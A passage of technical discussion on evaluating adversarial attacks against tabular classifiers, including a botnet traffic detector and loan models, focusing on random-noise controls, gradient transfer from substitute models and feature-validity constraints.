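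The pattern reversed on N-BaIoT, a botnet traffic dataset. TabICL's gap grew from 0.1 points at $\epsilon=0.05$ to 51.4 at $\epsilon=0.5$, while XGBoost's largest gap was 52.0 points. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the attack fooled XGBoost 64.7% of the time and random noise fooled it 26.1% of the time, so noise accounted for a good part of the attack's raw success rate.

The random-noise control is somewhat too easy to beat. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ changes a feature by only $\epsilon/2$ on average, whereas gradient attacks under this kind of limit often change most features by the full $\epsilon$. If this attack did so, the noise had only about 58% of the attack's $L_2$ length. Changing each feature by the same amount as the attack, but with a random sign, would better separate the effect of the perturbation's direction from the effect of its size.

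A rough calculation shows what such a control can detect. Suppose the logit has a derivative of magnitude 0.1 with respect to each of 100 features, and the attacker changes each feature by 0.2. If every change has the right sign, the logit falls by 2. If the signs are random, it typically moves by about 0.2 in either direction. A substitute model that gets 60 of the 100 signs right lowers the logit by 0.4, which is enough to move records near the threshold across it but is only a fifth of the drop achieved with the real gradient.

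An attacker with the detector's own gradient can confirm that it predicts the effect of a small change. A substitute's gradient may not predict how the detector responds, even when the two models agree on unaltered records, as the example with two equal features shows. Any claim that a transferred gradient works therefore needs a comparison with random changes of the same size. The GRU's gradient failed that comparison on boosted trees in the competition data. Fok and colleagues didn't test against random changes, and the loan-model comparison used only unaltered records as its control.

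Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every feature and enforced no relations between features, so many of their altered records may describe impossible traffic. For this reason, they call their result a weakness in "model space". Adding validity rules would also require a different control, because random noise would almost always break a rule such as a loan's instalment formula. A tester would have to repair the random records in the same way as the attacked ones before comparing them.
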